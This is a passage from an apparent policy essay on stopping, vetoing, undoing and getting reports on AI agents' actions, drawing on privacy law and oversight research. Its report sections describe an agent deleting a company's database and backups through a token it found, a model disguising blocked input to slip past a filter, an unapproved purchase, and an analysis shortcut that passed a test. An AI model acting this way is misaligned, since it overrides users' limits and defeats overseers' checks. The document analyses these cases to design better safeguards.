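Enforcement also has drawbacks. It works only on what the software controls, so it can't recall an email that the assistant has already sent to the restaurant, or end a program that the agent has started on another machine. An abrupt stop can also leave a task half done, for example when an agent has removed files from one folder and not yet written them to the next. Under Munirathinam's standard, an agent that receives a halt should take only the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state and then report what it has done,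 which requires a cooperating model. For such tasks, the software could give the model a few seconds to finish safely before cutting it off. It should stop deletions at once, since each extra second does more harm.

### How much happens before the stop takes effect

Even an enforced stop takes time. If an agent takes r unwanted actions per second, the number it completes is

N = r × (time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect).

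OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The figure applies to OpenAI's internal research jobs, so users cannot infer from it how quickly they can stop an agent in one of the company's products. An agent that deletes two emails a second would delete 70 more during a 35-second delay.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, attributes the delay to caching. The system briefly stores each job's permission to run the model instead of checking it continuously, so a job can continue for a while after OpenAI withdraws permission. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay. The system cuts off the model itself, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function into their program. *Control Room*, OpenAI's more detailed description of the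 system, adds that model output also stops if the system itself goes down. A user's agent could likewise pause whenever it loses contact with the stop button.

Stopping a model's output does not necessarily stop a command the model has already started. If the agent has launched a script that deletes two emails a second, the script can keep deleting emails after the model stops generating text. The time it takes to stop an agent should therefore be measured up to the last unwanted effect.

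People usually add much more delay than the mechanism does. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes an incident at OpenAI in September 2026. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first unwanted success, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Most of the delay therefore came after staff had noticed the problem. An agent deleting two emails a second would delete 18,000 in two and a half hours.

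How much a delay in stopping the agent matters depends on how long the harm takes. An agent deleting two emails a second needs 25 minutes to empty an inbox of 3,000. If a user presses stop after one minute and the agent takes another 35 seconds to stop, the user loses 190 emails and keeps 94 percent of the inbox. If the agent can delete everything with a single command, the same user saves nothing.

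In 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and the backups stored with it. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor, did this in nine seconds with one request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, described the incident on X as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), Crane was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing about it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, though the company eventually got the data back.

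Nine seconds is enough to read a short notice but hardly enough to work out what it means, find the stop button and press it. Even a user who managed this would have been too late if the provider didn't accept cancellations after receiving the request. Watching the agent more closely would not have given Crane a veto. When an action does all its damage in one step, the user must be able to refuse before that step, so the software must wait for the user's approval.

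When an action has many small steps, the developer can slow it down instead. If the software allows one deletion every five seconds, the agent deletes seven emails during a 35-second delay instead of 70. Emptying the inbox of 3,000 would then take more than four hours, which is acceptable if the job can run overnight. The agent could also work in batches of 50 and pause after each. The user would need to approve only the first few batches, since a mistaken rule for choosing emails will usually be visible by then.

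### When the agent finds another way

Stopping an agent ends its work, but refusing one command leaves the task in place. The agent may then look for another way to free a slot, fix an error or clear disk space. Sometimes the user wants this, as a programmer who refuses to let an agent erase a whole drive probably still wants more disk space. At other times, the new method produces the result that the user refused.

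OpenAI encountered this problem when its staff used a model built to work for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, while this one often kept trying. In one case, a filter blocked something the model was trying to use, and the model disguised it to get it through. The model accurately told the user in its comments that it was doing this to get around the filter, but the announcement did not prevent the workaround.

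As with the supplier invoices, each step can look fine on its own, so OpenAI added a second model that reviews the whole sequence to answer the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" If the sequence seems to be getting around a user's restriction, this monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI ran this test itself, on cases that had prompted the changes, so the result is weak evidence that the safeguards would catch workarounds nobody has seen yet.

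The PocketOS deletion shows a similar gap in a written rule. When asked to explain itself, the agent quoted an instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them, which ICAEW reproduces. The deletion went through Railway, not Git, so the rule didn't literally cover it, although its purpose plainly did. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises caution about such details because some of them come from the chatbot's own account. According to Crane, the agent was trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials and used an access token it had found. He says the company hadn't realised the token would permit the deletion.

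A refusal should cover the outcome as well as the command. A user who refuses to cancel Thursday's dinner presumably wants to eat with four friends that evening. An assistant that respects only the wording could still spoil the evening without cancelling the booking, by moving it to the following week or telling the guests that the dinner is off. The button "Keep this dinner" rules out all three actions because it states the outcome, whereas "Don't run this command" rules out only the cancellation.

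A refusal is harder to enforce when it protects an outcome than when it blocks a specific command. Software can recognise an exact cancellation request, but deciding whether a message to the guests would end the dinner takes judgement, and a model will sometimes get that wrong. Applying a refusal too broadly also blocks useful work. If "keep this dinner" blocked all messages to the guests, the assistant couldn't tell them that the restaurant had changed its entrance.

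One workable rule is to let the agent look for another way to get the same result after a refusal, but require the user's approval before it acts, even if that kind of action normally wouldn't need approval. The assistant could then propose moving the dinner to Friday, and the user could answer that one of the guests will have left the country. The user gets an extra question only when they have already shown that they care about the result. The software should also carry out exactly the request that the user saw, since the action an agent executes can differ from the one the user approved.

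Limiting the agent's access can block many ways of taking an action at once. With a token that couldn't delete data, the agent couldn't have deleted Crane's database, whatever command it tried. Such a limit is awkward when the agent needs the access for work the user wants, as a booking assistant does. In that case, the software can withhold permission to cancel until the user approves a cancellation, then grant it for that booking only.

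## What telling the user afterwards achieves

Suppose the assistant has cancelled Thursday's dinner and the user reads about it that evening. Under the simple model of a veto, this message is worth no more than silence unless the user can undo the cancellation. Some writers on privacy law think such notices do more good than that.

### The case for notice without consent

Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, agrees that people can't give meaningful consent to privacy policies, but argues that this defeats only the consent half of notice and consent. Consent requires a lot of understanding, because people who consent usually waive rights and take responsibility for what follows. Someone who only wants to know which companies hold their data needs to understand much less. A notice may therefore still be useful even if it tells people too little to support consent.

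A user who learns that a cloud storage service passes documents to other firms can ask where they go, or stop storing sensitive ones there. A notice can also alert people to rights they already have. Someone whose welfare benefits end can hardly challenge an automated decision without knowing it was automated. Susser adds that a notice can help even people who never read it, because regulators and advocacy groups can read it on their behalf, and having to write it makes a company examine what it does with data.

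Susser assumes that the law has already banned the most harmful practices, so someone who ignores every notice is still fairly safe. For an agent, the equivalent is limits in the software, such as an access token that can't delete a database. Without these limits, users would have to read the agent's messages to discover serious harm.

In *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*, Calo (2012) objects that critics of notice have mostly considered written notices. He describes "visceral" notices, which inform people through what they see, hear or feel. For example, lawmakers in Japan and the United States proposed making phone cameras play a shutter sound, so that people would know when someone photographed them. Calo also recommends showing people what a company has done with their own data instead of describing its practices in general.

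A camera makes its shutter sound as it takes a picture. The person being photographed can't veto that picture, but they can turn away before the next one or ask the photographer to delete the one just taken. An agent could likewise play a particular sound whenever it spends money, or show the user their calendar with Thursday's dinner crossed out.

Calo suggests that repeated experiences may not lose their effect as repeated messages do. The app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, since warnings that kept changing their appearance still lost their effect, though more slowly than unchanging ones. A sound that plays for two payments a week is more likely to keep its effect than one that plays for 200 actions a day. Calo claims only that regulators should test such notices before giving up on notice altogether.

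### Whether disclosure changes the discloser

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US law of 1999, required financial firms to send their customers yearly privacy notices. Most were hard to read. But Susser cites the legal scholar Peter Swire, who found that to write them, many firms had to work out, often for the first time, how data moved within the company and to outsiders. Many then decided to change some of these practices, whether or not any customer read the notices. Swire had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of these changes the firms would have made anyway.

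An agent's messages don't automatically lead its developer to examine its behaviour, because nobody at the company writes them. The developer would need another reason to examine that behaviour, such as compiling a regular public report on the actions that users reversed.

Restaurant hygiene grades once seemed to provide stronger evidence. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards that showed customers a restaurant's inspection grade. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent compared with the rest of California.

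In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the fall in illness with better data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before grading began, so illness there would probably have fallen anyway. The same method found a similar "effect" in other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading. The rise in inspection scores doesn't prove that hygiene improved, because inspectors may have become reluctant to deny a restaurant an A.

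Disclosure can also change behaviour for the worse. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) cites research in which hospital report cards helped healthier patients and left sicker ones worse off. A hospital that must publish its death rates has a reason to avoid patients who are likely to die. Similarly, a developer that published how often users reversed its agent's actions could lower that figure by preventing mistakes, but also by hiding the undo button or letting the agent favour actions that nobody can reverse.

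### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main argument resembles the formula for the catch rate. Mandated disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, firms convey it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it. Even interested people often don't use what they learn. Only about 15 percent of those who left retirement-saving seminars planning to change their investments did so. People also face such decisions in many areas of life at once, so a notice that would be manageable alone competes for attention with all the others.

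*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concludes that mandated disclosure fails, that no reform can repair it, and that it sometimes does more harm than good. It argues that disclosure can weaken other protections. American courts can strike out an oppressive contract term, often on the ground that the firm hid it. A firm that disclosed the term in the required form can answer that it hid nothing, even if no customer reads such forms. Lawmakers who have required a notice may also feel they have dealt with the problem.

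This conclusion is broader than the argument supports. Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize standard information that a lawmaker selects for everyone, and they accept that information sometimes helps people decide. A message saying that the assistant has cancelled Thursday's dinner is about the user's own plans, and the user needs no education to see why it matters. But their point about competing notices applies fully to an agent that sends 200 messages a day.

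Susser replies that critics like Ben-Shahar and Schneider judge notices only by whether they prepare people for informed decisions. A privacy policy that fails this test can still help an advocacy group, because the policy is public. An agent's messages normally go to one user, so no outsider can read them on the user's behalf unless the developer or the user arranges it. Much of Susser's case therefore applies to agents only if someone besides the user receives the messages.

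### What a report makes possible

| Use of the report | Does the user have to act? |
|---|---|
| Undoing the action | Yes, while it can still be undone |
| Compensation | Usually, though a provider can refund everyone affected |
| Changing the agent's permissions | Yes for personal settings, but the developer can restrict the agent for everyone |
| Scrutiny by others | No, if they receive the records |

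*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a case from early 2025 in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought a Washington Post reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking first. The reporter learned of the purchase from a credit card notification, in time to try to cancel it or dispute the charge. Agents often don't disclose their mistakes unprompted, but this notice didn't depend on the agent's honesty. However, a card company sees only payments, so it couldn't have alerted the reporter to other kinds of actions, such as cancelling a dinner.

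A report can also help the user set better limits. In another of Desai and Riedl's examples, a user asks an agent to get an urgent document to an office by 9 am, and the agent spends $150 on a courier. If the agent explains that it did this because the user called the document urgent and set no price limit, the user can set one for the next delivery, though the $150 is already spent.

Some problems don't show up in any single report. Desai and Riedl imagine an agent that has a budget of $450 for a record player and pays $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300. The agent's developer may earn a commission from the more expensive shop. The receipt is accurate and the price is within budget, so the user sees no reason to complain. An outside reviewer who compared thousands of purchases could notice a pattern of overpaying.

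Reports can protect people who don't read them, even without an outside reviewer. Suppose an agent makes the same mistake for 200 users, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reading the report and complaining. The chance that at least one complains is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98 percent.

If the developer then corrects the mistake, later users benefit even if they read nothing. A veto with a 2 percent catch rate would have stopped the mistake for only about four of the 200. But with a report, all 200 are left with the harm unless it can be undone, and the developer may ignore a single complaint. The calculation also doesn't apply to mistakes that depend on one user's circumstances, such as a guest leaving the country on Friday.

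Desai and Riedl expect commerce to put pressure on agents too, since shops and banks can refuse to deal with an agent that causes too many returns and disputed charges. This is plausible for purchases, because the seller learns about every return. But a restaurant that receives a cancellation can't tell whether the customer wanted it.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, distinguishes three ways to oversee an agent. Steering means setting its task and limits before it starts, real-time monitoring means following its work as it happens, and post-hoc auditing means reconstructing afterwards what it did. Passi and Singh studied these practices in a laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks.

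In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies, but it used one fly's data to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the test. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps, and a message reporting the final figures would have looked satisfactory.

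Few users could carry out such a review. Passi and Singh describe a task in which Magentic-One, a system of five agents, had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanation can be incomplete or wrong. Passi and Singh would rather let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it.

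Monitoring can catch a mistake earlier if the user knows what to look for. In another task, an agent had to classify the movements of a fly's legs. The lead researcher knew that a walking fly moves its left and right front legs alternately, and could check this on a plot without reading much. If the legs didn't alternate, something had gone wrong before the classification began.

Steering can prevent mistakes that the user foresees. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how much of the method to put in their instructions. The agent had to make its own assumptions when the instructions were short, but writing very detailed ones meant doing much of its work. Similarly, a user can forbid a calendar assistant to cancel dinners, but listing every plan that matters would take longer than making the changes by hand.

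Passi and Singh conclude that before adopting an agent, organisations should secure access to its logs and the right to an independent review. An employer can put these terms in a contract, but a person with a private AI assistant usually has to accept the developer's terms. A regulator or consumer group would therefore have to obtain that access for them.

### Undo as a late veto

An undo works like a veto that the user exercises after the action. Let q now be the share of unwanted actions that the user notices and reverses in time, and let ρ be the share of the harm that reversing them removes. In the original dinner example, acting first and offering an undo is worth

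9 − 20(1 − ρq),

leaving aside interruptions and wanted actions that the user reverses by mistake.

If undoing removes all the harm (ρ = 1), the user has to catch at least 55 percent of unwanted actions for the arrangement to beat never acting, just as with an ordinary veto. If it removes 80 percent, the user has to catch about 69 percent. If it removes only half, even a user who catches everything ends up with −1, so the assistant should ask first or leave bookings alone.

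When an action is fully reversible, acting first avoids delaying wanted actions while a message goes unanswered, and lets the user judge the actual result instead of a prediction. It may also give the user more time to object. If the restaurant keeps the table for a day after a cancellation, a user who checks messages every half hour on average will almost certainly see the notice in time, unless they are travelling or ill.

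Some undo buttons only delay an action. Gmail's "Undo Send", for example, holds an email for up to 30 seconds before sending it. This suits a person who has just pressed "Send" and noticed a mistake. If an agent sends the email, a user who checks their email once every half hour on average has about a 1.7 percent chance of doing so in time to stop it.

A developer therefore has to ask what an undo would restore. Software can put a moved file back if it recorded where the file was. Money can make up for overpriced eggs or a lost deposit, but it can't bring back an evening with a friend who has since left the country. A second email can tell the guests that the dinner is on after all, but they may already have made other plans. If an agent reveals a password, the user can change it, though someone may already have used it. Nobody can make a medical diagnosis secret again once an agent has revealed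 it.

An action may be only partly reversible. An assistant that moves a meeting can restore the calendar entry but can't unsend the invitations. It could change the calendar immediately and hold the invitations until the user has had time to object. An assistant cancelling a dinner reservation can't hold the messages back if the restaurant's own system emails the guests when it receives the cancellation.

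### How often people use a right to cancel

Since the 1970s, a US federal consumer rule has given buyers a veto after the fact by letting them cancel many door-to-door purchases within three business days. The seller must tell them about this right and give them a cancellation form. Jeff Sovern, a law professor, surveyed businesses that had to offer cooling-off periods and found that buyers seldom cancelled.

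A low cancellation rate doesn't show whether the right to cancel is useful, because it could have several explanations. Most buyers may have been satisfied, and sellers may have pushed less hard because they knew buyers could cancel. But buyers may also have overlooked the form, put off sending it, or been embarrassed to change their minds.

Undoing an agent's action should be easier in some ways than cancelling a doorstep purchase. It can take one click, and the user doesn't have to disappoint a salesperson. But a doorstep buyer knows that they bought something, while the user of an agent may not know that anything has happened.

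European Union law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, and since June 2026 sellers have had to provide an online function for this. The right doesn't cover hotel rooms, restaurant services or leisure activities booked for a particular date, which are among the things people would most like an assistant to arrange. It also doesn't help someone whose assistant has cancelled a booking they wanted to keep.

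### Rights to correct an error or contest a decision

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, applies when a person makes an error while dealing with someone else's "electronic agent". The term is broad enough to include an ordinary automated ordering system.

Suppose a customer orders 100 theatre tickets instead of 10, and the theatre's system charges their card without letting them check the order. The customer can cancel the purchase if they notify the theatre promptly after learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return the tickets, and haven't benefited from them. The theatre can't remove this right in its terms. It can avoid such cancellations by showing customers each order to confirm, so the rule gives sellers a reason to let customers correct mistakes before the sale.

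The rule fits less well when the user's own assistant orders the 100 tickets, because the rule covers an error "made by the individual", and the individual may have asked for only 10. A court might treat the assistant as the user's tool and its mistake as the user's own. But if the theatre displayed a confirmation page and the assistant clicked through it, the theatre could argue that it had offered a chance to correct the order. The user would then have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake or on a claim against the assistant's developer.

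Article 22 of the GDPR restricts when organisations may let software alone make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. They may do so only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make the contract exception easier to use.

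The United Kingdom has moved further towards remedies after the event. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on this took effect in February 2026, organisations no longer need a specific exception to make most significant decisions automatically. People usually have no veto beforehand, but organisations must tell them about the decisions and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

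These rights would help a job applicant rejected by an employer's agent, but they would rarely help a user whose own assistant cancelled a dinner, because the effect of such a cancellation is seldom significant enough. Like section 10, they require the person to discover the problem and pursue it. Corren counts this effort as part of the "consent burden", which includes asserting one's rights in court as well as deciding beforehand, so replacing a veto with an appeal may only postpone the user's work.

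### When to tell patients about AI tools

In September 2025, Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed in the medical journal JAMA a way for hospitals to decide whether to ask patients for permission to use an AI tool, merely tell them about it, or do neither. The decision depends on the tool's risk of physical harm and on whether patients can act on the information, such as by opting out or checking the result.

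| | Patient can do little with the information | Patient can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Neither ask nor tell | Tell |
| High risk | Tell | Ask for consent |

Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* criticises, among other things, how hospitals would measure risk under the scheme. Mello and colleagues count the risk that remains after a clinician has reviewed the tool's output, but they acknowledge that clinicians may be overworked or trust the tool too much. A tool could therefore be put in the "neither" box because of checks that often fail. This is a good objection to the risk estimates, but it doesn't show that telling patients would help. A patient is unlikely to spot an error in a scan when a radiologist has missed it. The hospital first needs to measure how many errors its clinicians catch.

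The critique also points to a tension in what the scheme expects of patients. Mello and colleagues worry about overloading them with information, yet hope that a daughter who learns that AI wrote her mother's nursing summary will check it and alert the nurse. These views are easier to reconcile than the critique suggests, because a leaflet about every AI tool in the hospital could overwhelm patients, while one line on a summary tells the daughter what to check. She may also know things that are missing from the software's data, such as which medicine made her mother ill last year. But the critique is right that there is little evidence on how well patients understand such notices or how often they act on them.

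The critique's most convincing objection is that the scheme rewards hospitals for underestimating risk, because the "neither" box requires no work. It cites a 2025 survey in which only 8 percent of healthcare organisations were "very confident" that they could identify emerging AI risks. One remedy would be to make notice the default and let a hospital drop it only after showing that a tool is safe enough.

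But notices can also do harm. Patients rated messages drafted by AI as more empathetic than those written by doctors, but rated the same messages lower once they learned that AI was involved. A patient who distrusts a good answer for this reason may end up with worse care. According to the critique, this harm is real, but evidence about messages and mammograms can't justify silence about every other tool.

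The dispute matters most when the risk is high but the patient can do little about it. Notice then offers no veto, so it has to be useful in one of the ways Susser describes, such as helping a patient complain after an injury. That works only if someone competent investigates complaints. The critique recommends that intermediaries evaluate tools on patients' behalf, but acknowledges that healthcare doesn't yet have them.

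### Who gets the blame

A notice can also change who takes the blame for an unwanted action. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the operator takes the harm, which protects the technology and its makers. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, much of the blame fell on the operators, although a control-room light had misled them about a valve that was stuck open.

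In 2022, after examining 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and shift responsibility to front-line staff. He would instead require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that its use is justified and that any human oversight of it works.

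Passi and Singh apply Elish's idea to agents. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users, "you're always in control". Passi and Singh object that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. A company could cite such a button, or a message the user never opened, as evidence that the user should have prevented the harm.

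A defender of notice can reply that the same message is evidence against the provider. Desai and Riedl cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a discount for bereaved travellers. The passenger had a screenshot of the answer, which helped his case. Air Canada argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to compensate him.

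When an agent acts, timing is often the most important evidence of whether the user could have stopped it. If the assistant cancelled the dinner and sent the message in the same second, the user had no chance to intervene. If the user had ten minutes to object but was on a plane, the provider may describe the silence as acceptance. The log should therefore record when the agent acted, when the user opened the message, and the last moment when a refusal or undo would have worked.

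The provider normally keeps these records, and Desai and Riedl expect companies to need them for litigation. A user who saw only an app message that has since disappeared is in a much weaker position. The agent's software could email the user a copy of each report on a consequential action, so the user still has the evidence if the provider later deletes or disputes its own log.

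## Building and testing a veto

An assistant that takes 200 actions a day can't ask about all of them, because its user would soon stop reading the questions. The developer has to decide which actions users should be able to veto, and later test whether users can stop those actions in practice.

### Sorting actions into five treatments

The software can forbid an action. Otherwise, the agent can ask and wait for approval, announce the action and allow time for objections, take it and report it afterwards, or take it without telling the user and only log it.

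The software first checks whether the user has already ruled the action out. If so, it forbids the action and the sorting ends there. For everything else, the developer can work through five questions in order:

1. Can the user undo the action completely, even after they next look at their messages? If so, the agent acts. It reports the action if the user would want to know about it, and otherwise does it silently.
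2. How large is the loss if the user didn't want it? If the loss is negligible, the agent acts and reports.
3. Who bears the loss? If someone who hasn't agreed to the action could suffer serious harm, the software forbids it even if the user would approve. If the action commits other people, or the user could lose a lot, the agent asks and waits.
4. Does the user know something relevant that the agent doesn't? If not, the agent acts and reports.
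5. Is the user present? If so, the agent announces the action and leaves a window. If not, it asks and waits.

The first question comes first because it settles most actions and the developer can usually answer it once for each tool. The answers belong in a table that the software reads, so that they don't depend on the agent's confidence.

An agent is bad at answering the fourth question because it can't list what it hasn't been told, so the question applies only to small losses. The user decides about large ones, even when the agent sees nothing left to ask. Users can set the boundary between small and large, say at £20.

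### A day of 200 actions

Here is an invented day for the assistant that looks after the user's calendar and email.

| Actions | Number | What settles it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching, reading email, checking opening hours | 121 | Nothing to undo | Do silently |
| Writing drafts, labelling email | 38 | Easy to undo, and of no interest to the user | Do silently |
| Moving the user's reminders, placing free holds on tables | 22 | Easy to undo, but the user would want to know | Do and report |
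| Acknowledging routine email | 7 | Permanent, but the loss is negligible | Do and report |
| Buying a £6 seat reservation, using up a £5 voucher | 4 | Permanent, small loss, user at their desk | Announce with a window |
| Cancelling the dinner, paying a £180 deposit, accepting invitations | 5 | Large loss, or other people are involved | Ask and wait |
| Starting paid trials, sending a colleague's sick note to a client | 3 | The user has ruled it out, or it could seriously harm someone else | Forbid |

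Nine notices remain: four announcements and five approval requests. One evening message can list the 29 reported actions and the 3 that the software blocked. If each notice is as long as the rewritten one about the dinner, the user needs about three minutes for all nine and just over a minute for the evening message.

The user hears nothing about the other 159 actions, so any sorting mistakes among them stay hidden. Suppose three of them each day should have been handled differently. If the evening message also shows five silent actions picked at random, it has only about a 9 percent chance of including at least one of the three. Over 30 days, that chance rises to about 94 percent. A user who recognises the mistake can then have the whole category moved.

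Nine notices a day may still be too many, since the students in the app-store experiment became less careful with fewer than five.

### Standing refusals

A standing refusal needs the user's attention only once. The user writes "Don't start paid trials" when they choose, and the software applies it as strictly to the hundredth attempt as to the first. Fatigue can then affect only the user's decisions about actions that no rule covers.

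If standing refusals reliably stop a share s of unwanted actions, and the user catches a share q of the rest, the overall catch rate is

s + (1 − s)q.

If rules stopped half of all unwanted actions and the user caught only one in five of the rest, 60 percent would be stopped in total. That exceeds the 55 percent break-even point in the original dinner example, so the agent would be worth using there.

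The drawback of a rule is that it applies even when there should be an exception. If all four guests have already cancelled, "Never cancel anything that involves other people" keeps a booking that nobody wants. A softer rule would make the agent ask in such cases. Users also can't foresee every mistake, but a £50 spending limit would have stopped the agent from buying the plane ticket to Japan. Rules about money, deletion or other people therefore prevent more unforeseen mistakes than rules about particular errands.

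### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Web browsers have offered standing refusals for years, but these have failed when websites could ignore them. Do Not Track, proposed in 2009, let users ask every website not to track them. Every major browser adopted it, but it never had legal force, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, say it failed because it relied on self-regulation. An earlier standard, which had websites describe their data practices in a browser-readable form, had failed for the same reason.

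Global Privacy Control (GPC) works in much the same way technically, but California's privacy law requires the companies it covers to comply. The browser adds a short line to every request as an instruction not to sell or share the user's data. California's 2022 settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora established that ignoring the signal breaks the law. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have taken enforcement action over GPC, and from 2027 California will require every browser to include it.

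Enforcement has helped, but much less than a user might expect. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 popular websites from Californian internet addresses in August 2025 with GPC switched on. Many sites record a visitor's privacy choices in a standard code that advertisers can read. Of the 1,310 sites that used an older version of this code, 610 (46.6 percent) recorded the refusal, as did 515 (47.2 percent) of the 1,092 that used the newer version. Hausladen and others had found only 15 percent for the newer version in April 2024.

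Recording a refusal does not ensure that others act on it. In Aziz and Wilson's data, 82.7 percent of advertisers never received either version of the code. Advertisers can also read the browser's own signal, but opting out by any method only slightly reduced the loading of advertising material, including tracking pixels. Some of the failures may be legal, since the law exempts smaller businesses and lets advertisers show ads to people who have opted out. Even so, users who turn on GPC will often be wrong to assume that their refusal has taken effect.

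Agents make it harder to pass on a refusal. A browser talks to each website directly, so it can attach the signal to everything it sends. An agent may hand part of the work to a second agent, which hands part of that to a third. In an example from Kochar and colleagues, an assistant asks a travel agent's software to book a trip, and that software passes the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent that the user has never heard of. If a user tells their assistant not to contact the dinner guests, the restaurant's booking agent can comply only if the instruction reaches it.

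Kochar and colleagues built eight prototypes that attach such preferences to the protocols agents use to communicate. The choice of protocol matters because some are more widely used than others. Of the 22 companies they examined in October 2026, 16 used the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, in their own products, and only five used Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. A prototype shows that a refusal can be sent along with a task, but, like Do Not Track, it doesn't give the receiving agent a reason to obey.

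### Article 88b

The European Union came close to giving browser signals legal force across its member states. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws that included a new Article 88b of the GDPR. According to PPC Land, the article would have required websites to let people give or refuse consent through an automated signal, and to respect the answer once technical standards existed. The duty would have applied to websites after two years and to the makers of all but the smallest browsers after four. Media companies would have been exempt. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities supported the idea.

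The Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed Article 88b from its draft of 18 June 2026. The final negotiating position, which ambassadors agreed on 21 October, also omits it. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that a website would instead have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. The June draft had set the wait at six months. None of this is law yet. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the two institutions have to negotiate. Parliament could still restore Article 88b, and a coalition of 19 civil society groups, businesses and academics asked for this in September, according to MLex's *Privacy, consumer groups call for end to cookie banners*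 (2026).

The case for the article is that people already answer the same question repeatedly, often on a page designed to get them to agree. The privacy group noyb says that only 3 to 10 percent of people want tracking, depending on the study, while manipulative banners get consent from up to 90 percent. The Commission expected the change to save businesses €820 million and the public sector €320 million.

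The main objections to a browser setting are that it would reduce revenue and give browser makers too much power. A Google-commissioned study by Implement Consulting Group estimated that the setting would cut consent rates by at least 60 to 65 percent and cost European businesses €40 to €50 billion a year in advertising revenue. Markeviciute adds in *The EU's plan to tackle 'cookie fatigue'* that small firms would have to switch to less effective ads. She also reports the European Tech Alliance's concern that a few browser makers would become gatekeepers between websites and their visitors.

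The concern about gatekeepers is reasonable, since whoever designs the setting can also steer the answer. The revenue estimate is harder to interpret. It uses the introduction of Apple's tracking prompt to predict the effect of a browser setting, and noyb objects that Google's argument assumes a single switch for all advertising, whereas the Commission would have let people consent to individual websites. Even if the estimate is right, part of the revenue it counts depends on refusal being tedious. Google also called the article a "proven-failed architecture" in its submission (quoted in Heer, 2026, *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners*). The best-known failure of this kind is Do Not Track, which lacked the legal duty that Article 88b would have added.

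Another objection is that the GDPR requires specific consent, and one general signal isn't specific. Someone who sets their browser to "yes to everything" doesn't know who will want their data or for what. The 19 groups answer that a signal should bind separately for each company and each purpose (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*).

The objection is sound for consent but weak against refusal. People who consent need to know what protection they are giving up, but those who refuse keep what they had, so they can sensibly refuse all tracking without studying each company. For the same reason, the standing refusals a user gives an agent can be broad, but standing permissions should be narrow. "Never spend more than £50 without asking" is a clear refusal, whereas "spend whatever you need" permits purchases the user has never imagined.

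### Hard denials and "always allow"

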